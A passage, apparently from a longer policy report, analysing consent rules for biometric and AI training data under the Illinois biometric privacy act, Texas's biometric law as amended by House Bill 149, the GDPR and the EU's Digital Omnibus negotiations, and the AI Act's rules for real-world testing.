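
Clayton Zellmer sued Facebook under the act, although he had never had an account. His friends had posted pictures of him, and Facebook computed a "face signature" from each to check whether he matched a user who had switched on tagging suggestions. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to require Facebook to get consent from strangers. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed, ruling that the act protects everyone, not just a company's users. Zellmer still lost, because the court found that the signatures could not identify him and so were not covered by the act.

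The building's owner could make this argument about Nadia, whose point matches nobody's. But courts look closely at what the software can do. A California judge recently let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims against Meta, Facebook's owner, continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta could identify her from the recordings (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). An owner who compared Nadia's point with other lists, or kept it until her next delivery, would be in a weaker position than Facebook.

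The safest solution is to ask before the camera starts. Workers could tap a badge or press a button, and the matcher would then check one face against one stored point while Nadia goes to the desk. This would not work for a shop that wants to spot known thieves, since a thief won't press the button. If the act applies to momentary scans, shops in Illinois cannot practically use face recognition to spot thieves, because they would need a signed release from every customer who walks in. People will disagree about whether this goes too far or is the main benefit of the law.

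### What 1,500 fingerprint scans are worth

Employers that use biometric scanners can scan the same workers thousands of times. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in the case of a White Castle worker who had to scan her finger to use the company's computer system. It held that each scan gave her a new claim. White Castle estimated that damages for its whole workforce could exceed $17 billion. The court doubted that legislators had intended to ruin businesses and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

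Illinois amended the act in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same limit applies if the company repeatedly discloses the person's data to the same recipient.

The Seventh Circuit's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) shows what is at stake. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, says the railroad scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. He could claim:

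| | Negligent violation | Reckless or intentional violation |
|---|---|---|
| If every scan counts | 1,500 × $1,000 = $1.5 million | 1,500 × $5,000 = $7.5 million |
| Under the amendment | At most $1,000 | At most $5,000 |

For 2,000 drivers with the same record, the highest possible total falls from $15 billion to $10 million. A driver might still recover a second time if the railroad also passed his fingerprints to another company without consent, because the amendment limits recovery for collection and disclosure separately.

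Clay argued that the old rule applied to him because he had sued before the amendment. Several trial judges had taken that view in other pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit disagreed, because Illinois applies changes in remedies to pending cases and the amendment had changed only what people can recover, not what companies must do. The judges added that a court may award less than the maximum. The ruling is a prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree. Bilyk reported in October that the drivers' class action against Union Pacific is continuing (*State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*, 2026).

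### Does the act deter misuse?

The act's supporters can point to companies that changed their practices. Clearview no longer sells to private businesses, and a court memo quoted by Biometric Update says the company's investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". Facebook settled a suit over its tagging feature for $650 million. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the deal, it announced that it would shut the feature down and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Facebook cited public concern and unclear rules, so the act was probably only one of its reasons.

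The threat of lawsuits also influences how companies design products. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) recommends creating and storing biometric data only on the user's device, where the company cannot access it. This protects privacy because someone who breaks into the company's servers won't find the data there.

Critics say the act mostly produces settlements. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says plaintiffs' lawyers used the fear of ruinous damages to inflate their demands. The firm defends companies, but this is plausible, because few directors would risk a trial with billions of dollars at stake, even over a weak claim. Google has settled for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Settlements like these compensate people without establishing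 whether the company broke the law. The act lets judges order a company to change its conduct, but it does not mention trained models. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete such models under a different law.

The amendment should shrink these settlements, according to experts who spoke to Law360 for *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). The drivers in Clay's case argued that it also removes a company's reason to stop scanning workers unlawfully, because further scans of the same worker add nothing to the damages the company owes. The Seventh Circuit replied that every change in damages affects behaviour, which is true but does not answer their argument.

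Still, the remaining penalty is large compared with the cost of complying. An employer that recklessly collects data from 50 workers risks a penalty of up to $250,000, which it could avoid with a policy and 50 signed forms. That should persuade most employers to hand out the forms, but it gives them no reason to give up the scanner. The act is more restrictive for a business like Clearview, or a shop that scans everyone who comes in, because they cannot collect the signatures. A worker who does not want to give her fingerprint may get only a form from the act, which she has to sign to keep her job.

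## The Texas biometric law and its exemption for AI training

Texas used to have a biometric consent rule much like the one in Illinois. Since 1 January 2026, companies there can usually train AI models on people's faces without their consent. They need consent mainly when they use a system to identify someone.

### Consent before capture

The Texas law, whose current text is in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect in 2009 and covers the same body measurements as the Illinois act. Before capturing one of these measurements for a commercial purpose, a company must inform the person and get her consent, which need not be in writing. The company must then protect the measurement with reasonable care and destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. It may pass the measurement on only in a few situations, such as to complete a payment the person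 requested.

The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, five times the largest fixed damages under the Illinois law. But only the Texas attorney general can sue under the law, and any penalty goes to the state. A Texan whose face a company scanned without asking can complain to the attorney general.

For nearly 13 years, no attorney general used the law. ZwillGen's *Don’t Mess With Texas* (2024), a law firm's commentary, reports that some people considered it a paper tiger.

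### Meta and Google

In February 2022 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over the tagging feature that had already cost the company $650 million in Illinois. According to his office, Facebook turned the feature on for all Texans in 2011 without explaining it, then ran face recognition on virtually every face in the photographs they uploaded. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years, the most any single state had won in a suit of its own. That sum equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, though Paxton had alleged billions of them.

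According to ZwillGen, the deal also lets Meta describe a planned use of biometric data to the attorney general. If he does not object then, he can object later only if circumstances change or the description was misleading.

Paxton sued Google in October 2022 over faces and voices its products had recorded. Google signed a $1.375 billion settlement three years later, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google* (2025). The sum also covers claims about location tracking and private browsing, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was for biometric data.

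Both suits challenged AI training as well as the products. Huffman and Treas (2022), in *Texas Enforcement of Biometric Law Focuses on Artificial Intelligence*, read Paxton as arguing that improving a model could by itself be a commercial purpose, a term the law does not define. He also counted capturing and keeping a faceprint as separate violations, which would double the maximum penalty to $50,000 per person. If all million people in the collection used to train Marta's face matcher had been Texans, the company could have faced up to $50 billion in penalties. Because Meta and Google settled, no court decided whether Paxton was right about training.

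### What House Bill 149 changed

In June 2025 Texas adopted House Bill 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Its sponsors wanted to protect privacy while encouraging the safe development of AI, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Most of the act bans harmful uses of AI, such as designing a system to encourage suicide, but it also added four clauses to the state's biometric law.

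Under clause (b-1), a company cannot claim that someone knew about a scan and agreed to it just because her picture is on the internet, unless she made the picture public herself. Frost Brown Todd's *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers* gives the example of a company that scrapes social media to build a face recogniser. If a woman's cousin posted a wedding photograph with her in it, the company cannot treat the post as her consent.

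It is less clear what happens if Marta posted the photograph herself. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the clause to mean that companies do not have to ask people about pictures those people published themselves. But the clause only leaves open the possibility that posting a picture counts as consent, and Marta may not have imagined that anyone would measure her face. Perkins Coie's *Texas Enacts Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* adds that the law does not define what counts as making an image public. Marta might, for example, have shared the picture with 300 friends, one of whom copied it to an open page.

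Under clause (e)(2), the biometric law no longer applies to the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless "a system is used or deployed" to identify a specific individual. *H.B. No. 3755* (Capriglione, 2025), an earlier bill by the same legislator, would have denied developers the exemption if they did the training "for the purpose of" identification. The final wording depends on what somebody does with the system, perhaps years later, rather than on the developer's purpose. Since a company must get consent before it captures a face, it may discover only afterwards that it should have asked.

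The clause also doesn't mention "capture", the act that requires consent. A strict reader could conclude that a developer must still get consent before measuring a face and is exempt only from the duties that apply afterward. Alston & Bird reads the clause as lifting the consent requirement for training. Legislators probably intended this, since another clause refers to identifiers "captured for the purpose of training".

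Clause (e)(3) exempts AI systems developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate crime, fraud, harassment and security incidents, even when they identify people. None of the biometric law applies to these systems, including its limits on sharing data and its deadline for destroying it, although Texas's general privacy act of 2023 also covers biometric data. In Illinois, a shop can hardly use face recognition to spot known thieves, but the Texas biometric law no longer prevents this.

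The industry had asked for clarity on this point. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) reports that some companies had withheld products from Texas because they did not know whether security was a commercial purpose. The association represents the sellers, but its complaint is fair, because a system meant to detect burglars cannot depend on their consent. The association also counts door access systems as security, so an office block in Houston might not need Daniel's consent. The clause has no rule for systems with two purposes, such as a camera used both to detect thieves and to record how often each customer visits.

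Clause (f) applies when a company captures data for training and later puts it to another commercial use that is not exempt. Whoever holds the data must then follow the law's rules on possession and destruction, and faces its penalties. The clause does not mention notice or consent. Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy* (2025) nevertheless concludes that all the duties return, including consent, if the later use is identification, and the Security Industry Association agrees. They may be right, because identification would also end the exemption in clause (e)(2).

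### Three systems under the new rules

Suppose a company in Austin trains models on photographs of 100,000 Texans, including Marta, and sells them to local businesses. The consent it needs depends on what the models do:

| System | Consent from people in the training data | Consent from people it is used on |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion classifier in a shop | None | Probably none, but the wording is unclear |
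| Face matcher that recognises a hotel's returning guests | Before the company measures their faces | Before the hotel scans them |
| Emotion classifier that a buyer turns into a face matcher | None at first; unclear after the change | Before the buyer scans them to identify them |

The emotion classifier guesses from a person's face whether they are pleased or annoyed. The company can train it without asking anyone, even if strangers posted the photographs, because clause (b-1) applies only when the law requires consent. A shop then uses the classifier with a camera pointed at Daniel while he queues. Perkins Coie reads the exemption as covering the deployment of systems that do not identify people. But clause (e)(2) lists developing, training, evaluating, disseminating and offering a system, and does not mention deployment, whereas clause (e)(3) does. On a strict reading, the shop would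 need Daniel's consent if the software recorded the geometry of his face.

The hotel wants to greet returning guests by name and offer them better rooms. Because this purpose is commercial and unrelated to security, the hotel must tell each guest and get consent before scanning. It will have the same problem with visitors who have not agreed that the office block had with Nadia. The Austin company also needs consent from Marta and the others in its collection, because its customer uses the matcher to identify people. If the company had built and sold the same matcher only for catching thieves, it would not have needed anyone's consent. A company that sells to both hotels and security firms would be wise to ask everyone, since the law does not specify how the exemption applies to training when only some buyers qualify.

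In the remaining case, a shopping centre buys the emotion classifier and trains it further to recognise regular customers. It must ask for consent from the customers it scans, and probably from the people whose faces it uses for the extra training. It is less clear who, if anyone, has obligations to Marta. If the Austin company had kept her face measurements and supplied them to the shopping centre, clause (f) would apply to both. If it sold only the model's parameters, the shopping centre holds no measurement of Marta, and clause (f) does not protect her. The company may still have broken the law, because clause (e)(2) does not specify who has to use the system for identification. Read literally, the clause could allow a buyer's decision to make the company's earlier training unlawful.

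House Bill 149 protects developers from liability for what others do with their systems, but that defence may not apply to violations of the biometric law. It is in chapter 552 of the code, along with two others: 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, and a bar on penalties for systems that nobody has deployed. The biometric law is in chapter 503, but House Bill 149 makes any violation of it a violation of section 552.054 as well. The attorney general might therefore be able to choose which chapter to sue under. Under chapter 503, he could seek up to $25,000 per violation without waiting 60 days. Under chapter 552, he could seek $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, but the developer would have all three defences. A careful developer would forbid buyers, in its sales contracts, from using the system to identify people, which might at least persuade the attorney general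 to pursue the buyer instead.

### Government cameras and hospital patients

The biometric law applies only to commercial purposes, so it does little to restrict the police. Section 552.054 bars state and local government bodies from developing or deploying AI to identify a specific person, using biometric data or images gathered from public sources without her consent, if the gathering would infringe her rights under the constitution or another law. Gathering that infringes those rights was already unlawful, so the section mainly adds a penalty. Its definition of biometric data also excludes anything generated from a photograph or video, and most face recognition uses data of that kind. A police search of Clearview's scraped pictures might still violate the section, but only if the scraping infringed the rights of the person in them. The section does not cover public universities or hospital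 districts.

Under Section 552.051, anyone who provides health care and uses AI in relation to it must tell the patient by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The section does not give patients a right to refuse the use of AI. If Sam's hospital were in Texas, it would have to tell him about the lung cancer model. The notice must be clear and in plain language, though it can be a link to a web page.

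Sam might not learn much from the disclosure. The hospital has to tell him that he is "interacting with" an AI system, an odd description of software that reads his scan. It does not have to explain how often the model is wrong or how much his doctor relied on it when recommending a biopsy. Ruth, whose old scan helped train the model, would not be told anything.

### Should the law regulate training or use?

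Supporters of the Texas approach can argue that it addresses what people fear most, that a stranger can find out who they are. The hotel meets its guests and can easily ask for their consent, unlike a developer with a million photographs. A company that wants to detect drowsy drivers can train on faces of every age and skin colour, including people it could never have contacted. A rule about use is also harder to escape than the Illinois act was for Microsoft and Amazon, because a hotel in Dallas has to scan its guests there.

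The main objection is that Marta loses her say. She might object to abilities other than identification. For example, an employer could use the emotion classifier to score call-centre workers on how cheerful they look, and she may not want her face to help with that. If Paxton's reading of the old law had prevailed, the company would have needed her permission.

The exemption also covers storage, so the biometric law no longer requires the company to protect the training measurements or destroy them by a deadline. This part is hard to justify, because the cost of contacting a million people is no reason to store their faceprints carelessly. Legislators could have dropped consent for training and kept the rules on storage.

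Another weakness of clause (f) is that it applies to the data and not to the model. The Austin company can delete every measurement and still sell the parameters, which gives the buyer software already trained on faces. The buyer's own customers are protected because they must still agree before it identifies them, but Marta cannot object to the use of her data to build the software.

Colorado, by contrast, has since July 2025 required nearly every organisation to obtain consent before collecting biometric data, according to Biometric Update. As in Texas, only public officials can enforce the rule.

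A rule about use also depends on someone noticing when the use changes, and a shopper cannot see that the camera above the till has switched from detecting moods to recognising faces. If someone does complain, chapter 552 lets the attorney general demand a description of the system's purpose and training data. ZwillGen expected him to bring a few large cases against large companies, which would mean no action against most shops.

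Paxton is about to leave office. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). Johnson will also have to decide how to read the unclear clauses of House Bill 149, at least until a court rules on them.

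## European data protection law, where a right to object often replaces consent

The GDPR covers personal data used to train or run an AI system, whatever the system does, but consent is only one way to comply. Companies that train AI on Europeans' data usually tell them and let them object, rather than asking for consent. The European Union has been debating since November 2025 whether to write this practice into law.

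### Six grounds, and an extra condition for sensitive data

Article 6 of the GDPR requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. The person may have consented, or the organisation may need the data for a contract with her, to obey a law, to save someone's life, or to carry out an official task. The sixth ground is a legitimate interest, meaning a purpose of the organisation or someone else that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh.

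The law does not rank consent above the other legal grounds, but it sets strict conditions for it. People must agree freely and by a clear act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. They must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which is a problem for a developer who has already trained a model. The contract ground rarely helps, because training is usually not needed to provide the service. A social network, for example, can show people each other's posts without training a chatbot on them. Private developers therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interest.

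Article 9 adds a condition for special category data, which covers health, religion, sexuality, ethnicity, political views and similar matters. Organisations may not use such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, some kinds of research, and data that the person has obviously made public, but not legitimate interest.

A photograph of a face is ordinary personal data, but a measurement of the face used to identify someone is special category data. If the company that trained a face matcher on Marta's photographs had been in Berlin, it would probably have needed her explicit consent, as in Illinois.

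The EU's Court of Justice reads the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include information that reveals a sensitive fact by inference, such as the name of a man's husband. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains a model on millions of web pages, because some of the pages are bound to mention a person's illness or religion.

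### Weighing a company's interest against everyone else's

Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to train a customer-service chatbot to write natural Portuguese, using two million posts from a public forum. To rely on legitimate interest, it has to pass a test of purpose, necessity and balance.

The purpose must be lawful, definite and real. Commercial purposes can qualify, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details. Building a chatbot for Portuguese shops would qualify, but collecting posts in case they prove useful one day probably would not.

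Necessity means that the company has no less intrusive way to reach its goal about as well. It should not use two million posts if 200,000 would be enough, or leave names in them if a model trained without the names would be as good.

Finally, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people who wrote the posts or appear in them. It has to consider what those people could reasonably expect, what might happen to them, whether any of them are children, and how sensitive the posts are. Someone who asked about a broken dishwasher in 2009 may not mind, but someone who described her debts under her own name may object strongly, and she can hardly have expected a chatbot to learn from her post. The company can change the outcome by adding safeguards, such as removing names, announcing its plan months ahead, or dropping the posts of anyone who asks.

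Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object when an organisation relies on legitimate interest to process their data. This is weaker than a right to refuse consent, because the organisation can use the data of anyone who does not object. People must also object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can continue using the data if it shows compelling reasons. Only an objection to direct marketing is absolute. Many companies nevertheless accept objections to AI training without asking for reasons, since this helps them pass the balancing test for legitimate interest.

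### Meta trains on public posts

In 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train AI on what they had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, and that it had a legitimate interest in doing so. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads its supervision for the whole EU. The commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan in June.

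Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with AI training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its chatbot, but not their private messages to friends. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form that did not require a reason. People who objected after 27 May could keep only their future posts out of training.

On 21 May the Irish commission said that Meta had followed its recommendations by making the notices clearer, the form easier to use and the notice period longer. The commission did not formally approve the plan, but it took no step to stop the training and asked Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards were working.

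A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate purpose, and that Meta could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means because training needs large amounts of data that cannot be fully anonymised. In weighing Meta's interest against users' rights, it noted that search engines could already find the posts and that Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users had known of the plan since 2024, and could object or make their posts private.

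The court had more difficulty with sensitive data. Suppose Jonas has no Facebook account, but his sister wrote in a public post in 2016 that he was starting chemotherapy. Because Jonas did not publish this himself, the exception for data that people publish about themselves doesn't apply. The court adopted a rule from case law on search engines, under which the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the information. This rule is sensible for a search engine, because Jonas can search for his name and find the page, but he has no comparable way to discover that his sister's post is in a training collection. Meta provided a form for people without accounts, but Jonas would have had to know about the plan to look for it.

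The ruling came from summary proceedings, in which a court examines a case quickly, and nobody could appeal it. It still influenced Hamburg's data protection authority, which dropped the urgent measures it had been preparing against Meta. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's application because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

noyb's main argument was that Meta should simply have asked. The Court of Justice had already refused in 2023 to accept Meta's interest in personalised advertising as a reason to do without consent, and noyb could not see why training a chatbot should count for more. It also argued that people lose their other GDPR rights, such as correction and deletion, once a model has absorbed their data. Meta replied that its models need European data to understand Europe's dialects, humour and local references.

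Meta probably didn't need everybody's posts to train its AI model. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb, only 7 percent wanted the company to train AI on their data. At that rate, about 18 million of Facebook's roughly 260 million EU users would agree, and if each had written 1,000 words in public, Meta would have 18 billion words. The people who agreed might be unusually young or keen on technology, and Meta would get much less text in small languages such as Maltese. Still, the court could have asked how much worse the model would be with volunteers' data alone.

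### When unlawful training affects deployment

After Meta's pause in 2024, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for its view on AI models in general. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interest and set out the test described above. Its examples of interests that could qualify included developing a chatbot that helps users and developing a system that detects fraud.

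The Board also rejected, as a general rule, developers' frequent claim that a trained model contains no personal data because its parameters are only numbers. It regards a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person, through deliberate attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge each model individually, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably use. On this approach, the faint traces that Öztürk and Marcel measured in face matchers could determine whether the GDPR applies to the parameters.

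The answer matters most if the developer broke the law. Suppose the Lisbon company has already finished the chatbot when the Portuguese regulator finds that it had no legal ground for training on the forum posts, because it ignored the people who had written about their debts. Whether anyone may run the chatbot depends on which of three scenarios applies.

In one scenario, the Lisbon company runs the chatbot itself and the model still contains personal data. The regulator has to examine whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects whether deployment is lawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest again to run the chatbot, the earlier violation counts against it in the balancing test.

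In another case, the company sells the chatbot to a bank, and the model still contains personal data. The bank is not at fault for the training, but it has duties of its own. Before using the model, it should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check has to be. If the bank doesn't check, its own use of the model could be unlawful.

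In the remaining scenario, the company makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it, so the GDPR does not apply to the model. The GDPR does apply to the questions that the bank's customers type in, but the unlawful training doesn't make the bank's use of those questions unlawful.

This last rule rewards developers for building models that don't leak personal data, which protects the people whose data was used. It also means that a developer can take posts unlawfully and keep what the model learned from them. The Board would reply that regulators can still punish the training itself with a fine or an order to delete some or all of the collected data, or even the model. But if a regulator imposes only a small fine, the company would be better off than a competitor that had asked permission.

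The opinion isn't formally binding as a court judgment is, but regulators generally follow the Board. It did not cover special category data or automated decisions. It required a separate assessment of nearly every model, so developers did not get the clear permission some had hoped for.

### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would have explicitly added AI to the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, summarises it as letting companies rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI systems, under certain conditions. The balancing test would have stayed, as would any other law that expressly requires consent. In return, people would have received an unconditional right to object, stronger than their right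 under Article 21.

A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) dealt with sensitive data that end up in a training collection by accident. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, contains a detailed version. The developer must take steps to keep sensitive data out and erase any it finds. If erasing them would mean rebuilding the model, it must stop the model from revealing them or using them to produce answers. The exception does not apply to developers that need sensitive data for their purpose, or to what users type into a chatbot. Under this rule, Meta would not have needed the Cologne court's borrowed reasoning about Jonas, but it would have had to look for posts like his sister's.

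The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would no longer be personal for an organisation that had no realistic way of identifying the people concerned, even if someone else could. The GDPR might then not have applied to a developer that received coded hospital records without the key. Patients would have had no right to consent or object, as is already the case for American patients like Ruth.

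### Rejection, return and approval

The proposal needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states vote. In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they opposed the new definition of personal data. According to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, they favoured the clause on AI training provided that safeguards accompanied it.

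The governments were harder to persuade. Their first draft, in February, dropped the new definition and a planned change to the rules on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed both deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft, dated 15 April, also removed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled.

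Five weeks later, on 21 May, a new draft brought the idea back as an introductory passage, which guides judges but creates no rights or duties by itself (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). The passage allowed legitimate interest "where appropriate" and asked developers for safeguards, but did not list an unconditional right to object among them. One listed safeguard was meant to stop models from revealing personal data, but the draft said developers should "protect against non-disclosure", which means the opposite.

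Some governments thought this was too little. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark regretted the loss of Article 88c and found it hard to see "any real simplification" for AI. At the end of June, a group of countries led by Germany and Poland blocked the draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). EDRi says some of them wanted more room for AI training.

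Ireland began chairing the Council in July, and by September it had put an article on AI back into the text, now numbered 88bis. noyb's *KI* (2026), a statement on the leaked draft, says that Germany wanted to go further and limit people's rights to be informed by AI companies and to have false data corrected. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had never had special rules for one technology. Several countries had pressed for a right to object, and Ireland added a reference to Article 21, which contains that right.

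The Council approved its position on 21 October 2026 in document ST 14756/2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. According to noyb, Germany nevertheless supported the AI article.

People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) says the article would automatically make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, because it presumes that the company's interest outweighs everyone else's. Rudl describes a milder change, with training allowed without consent if it serves a legitimate interest and Article 6 remaining the legal ground. Article 6 contains the balancing test, so the company would still have to carry it out. If noyb is right, someone like the woman who wrote about her debts would have to show why her case is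 an exception, whereas now the Lisbon company has to show that its interest prevails.

The two versions differ more clearly on the right to object. The Commission proposed an unconditional right. The governments that softened its text in the spring ended up with a weaker safeguard, because the Council's article refers to Article 21, under which people must give reasons and companies can refuse. noyb points out that Article 21 would apply even if the new article did not mention it, so the reference adds nothing.

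### The case for an AI clause

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, counts the AI clause among the proposal's gains because doubt about the legal ground has held back AI development in Europe. The Board's opinion left each developer to make its own assessment and hope that the regulator agreed. Meta can pay lawyers to do this and survive a year's delay, but a European start-up may give up or train its model elsewhere.

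CERRE also argues that developers and the people in the data often want the same thing. A model trained on too little Slovenian will serve Slovenians badly, and a developer who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly needs data about women. The Council's May draft mentions removing bias as a purpose that should count in the developer's favour. Relying on consent for such data could leave out the people the model needs to represent, as in the example of the American lung scans.

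*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends both the AI clause and the exception for stray sensitive data. The exception is harder to do without. Taken literally, the Court of Justice's ruling on batches that mix sensitive and other data could make nearly every large language model unlawful in Europe, and nobody has tried to enforce that. An unenforced rule that everyone breaks protects people less than one that requires developers to search for sensitive data and erase it.

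Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection, told a conference in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). He said that the GDPR amendments largely followed the case law and the Board's opinions. That is a fair description of Article 88c as the Commission first wrote it, which mostly restated what the Board had accepted and the Cologne court had applied, but it is less convincing for Article 88bis if noyb reads that article correctly.

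### The case against it

Critics say the clause gives away people's data. Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation". It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they wrote decades ago. He also thinks it would mainly benefit American companies, because few European firms have comparable stores of data. The clause may help start-ups, as supporters say, but it would also help Google and Meta, which have far more posts to train on.

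EDRi worries that a test for individual cases would become a general permission. It also complains that the Commission proposed the package without properly assessing its effects. That complaint is reasonable, because the law being changed protects 450 million people. Germany had the same complaint about the package's cookie rules.

*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, calls the right to object largely theoretical once a developer has trained the model. Objecting can still keep data out of training if people hear of the plan in time. A useful law on objections would therefore set how long a company must wait between announcing its plan and starting to train, and what it must do to reach people like Jonas who have no account. The disputed drafts focus instead on the legal ground for using the data.

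### Parliament has yet to decide

The Parliament's position is still open. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026 that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft leaves out some issues because the political groups disagree. Members then proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

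The two members in charge of the file disagree. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, told a consumer event that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party, says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. According to Ströbele Romero, Salla would also like a trade deal that makes American firms pay for European data.

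Their groups disagree just as much. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scored more than 1,000 amendments by whether they would lower or raise people's protection. It counted 248 from the European People's Party that would lower it and 24 that would raise it, compared with 25 and 37 from the social democrats. The site campaigns for privacy, and a different judge would score some amendments differently, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

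The Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027. McGrath hopes it will do so in the first quarter, while an adviser to one of the members expects it to take longer. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiations only after the Parliament has settled its position. Until they finish, the GDPR applies in its current form, and a company that trains on public posts has to pass the same test that Meta faced in 2025.

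### Consent from people who are tested

The rules are stricter when a company tests an unfinished system on people. The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 60 lets developers test such systems in real conditions, normally for up to six months, before putting them on the market. Under Article 61, participants must first give informed consent.

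If a company tests a program that ranks applications for warehouse jobs and Elena applies, the company has to tell her the aim of the test, how long it lasts and what inconvenience it may cause her. It must also tell her that she can refuse, or leave later, without giving a reason and without being disadvantaged. The company must explain how she can ask it to disregard or reverse the program's ranking, and give her a dated copy of her consent. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people concerned and the police must delete their data afterwards.

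The law protects Elena much better than the thousands of people whose old applications trained the program, who may have received only a notice and an objection form. The difference is defensible, since Elena could lose a job because of the test, while the training had no effect the others would notice. But Elena may suspect that refusing will annoy the employer, whatever she is promised. The law can't fully remove that doubt, and the best remedy is probably for the company not to let the employer find out who refused.

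In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments postpone parts of the act so that the standards that developers need can be ready first. The Commission's proposal would have allowed real-world testing of more kinds of product without changing the consent rule in Article 61.

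### Decisions without a human

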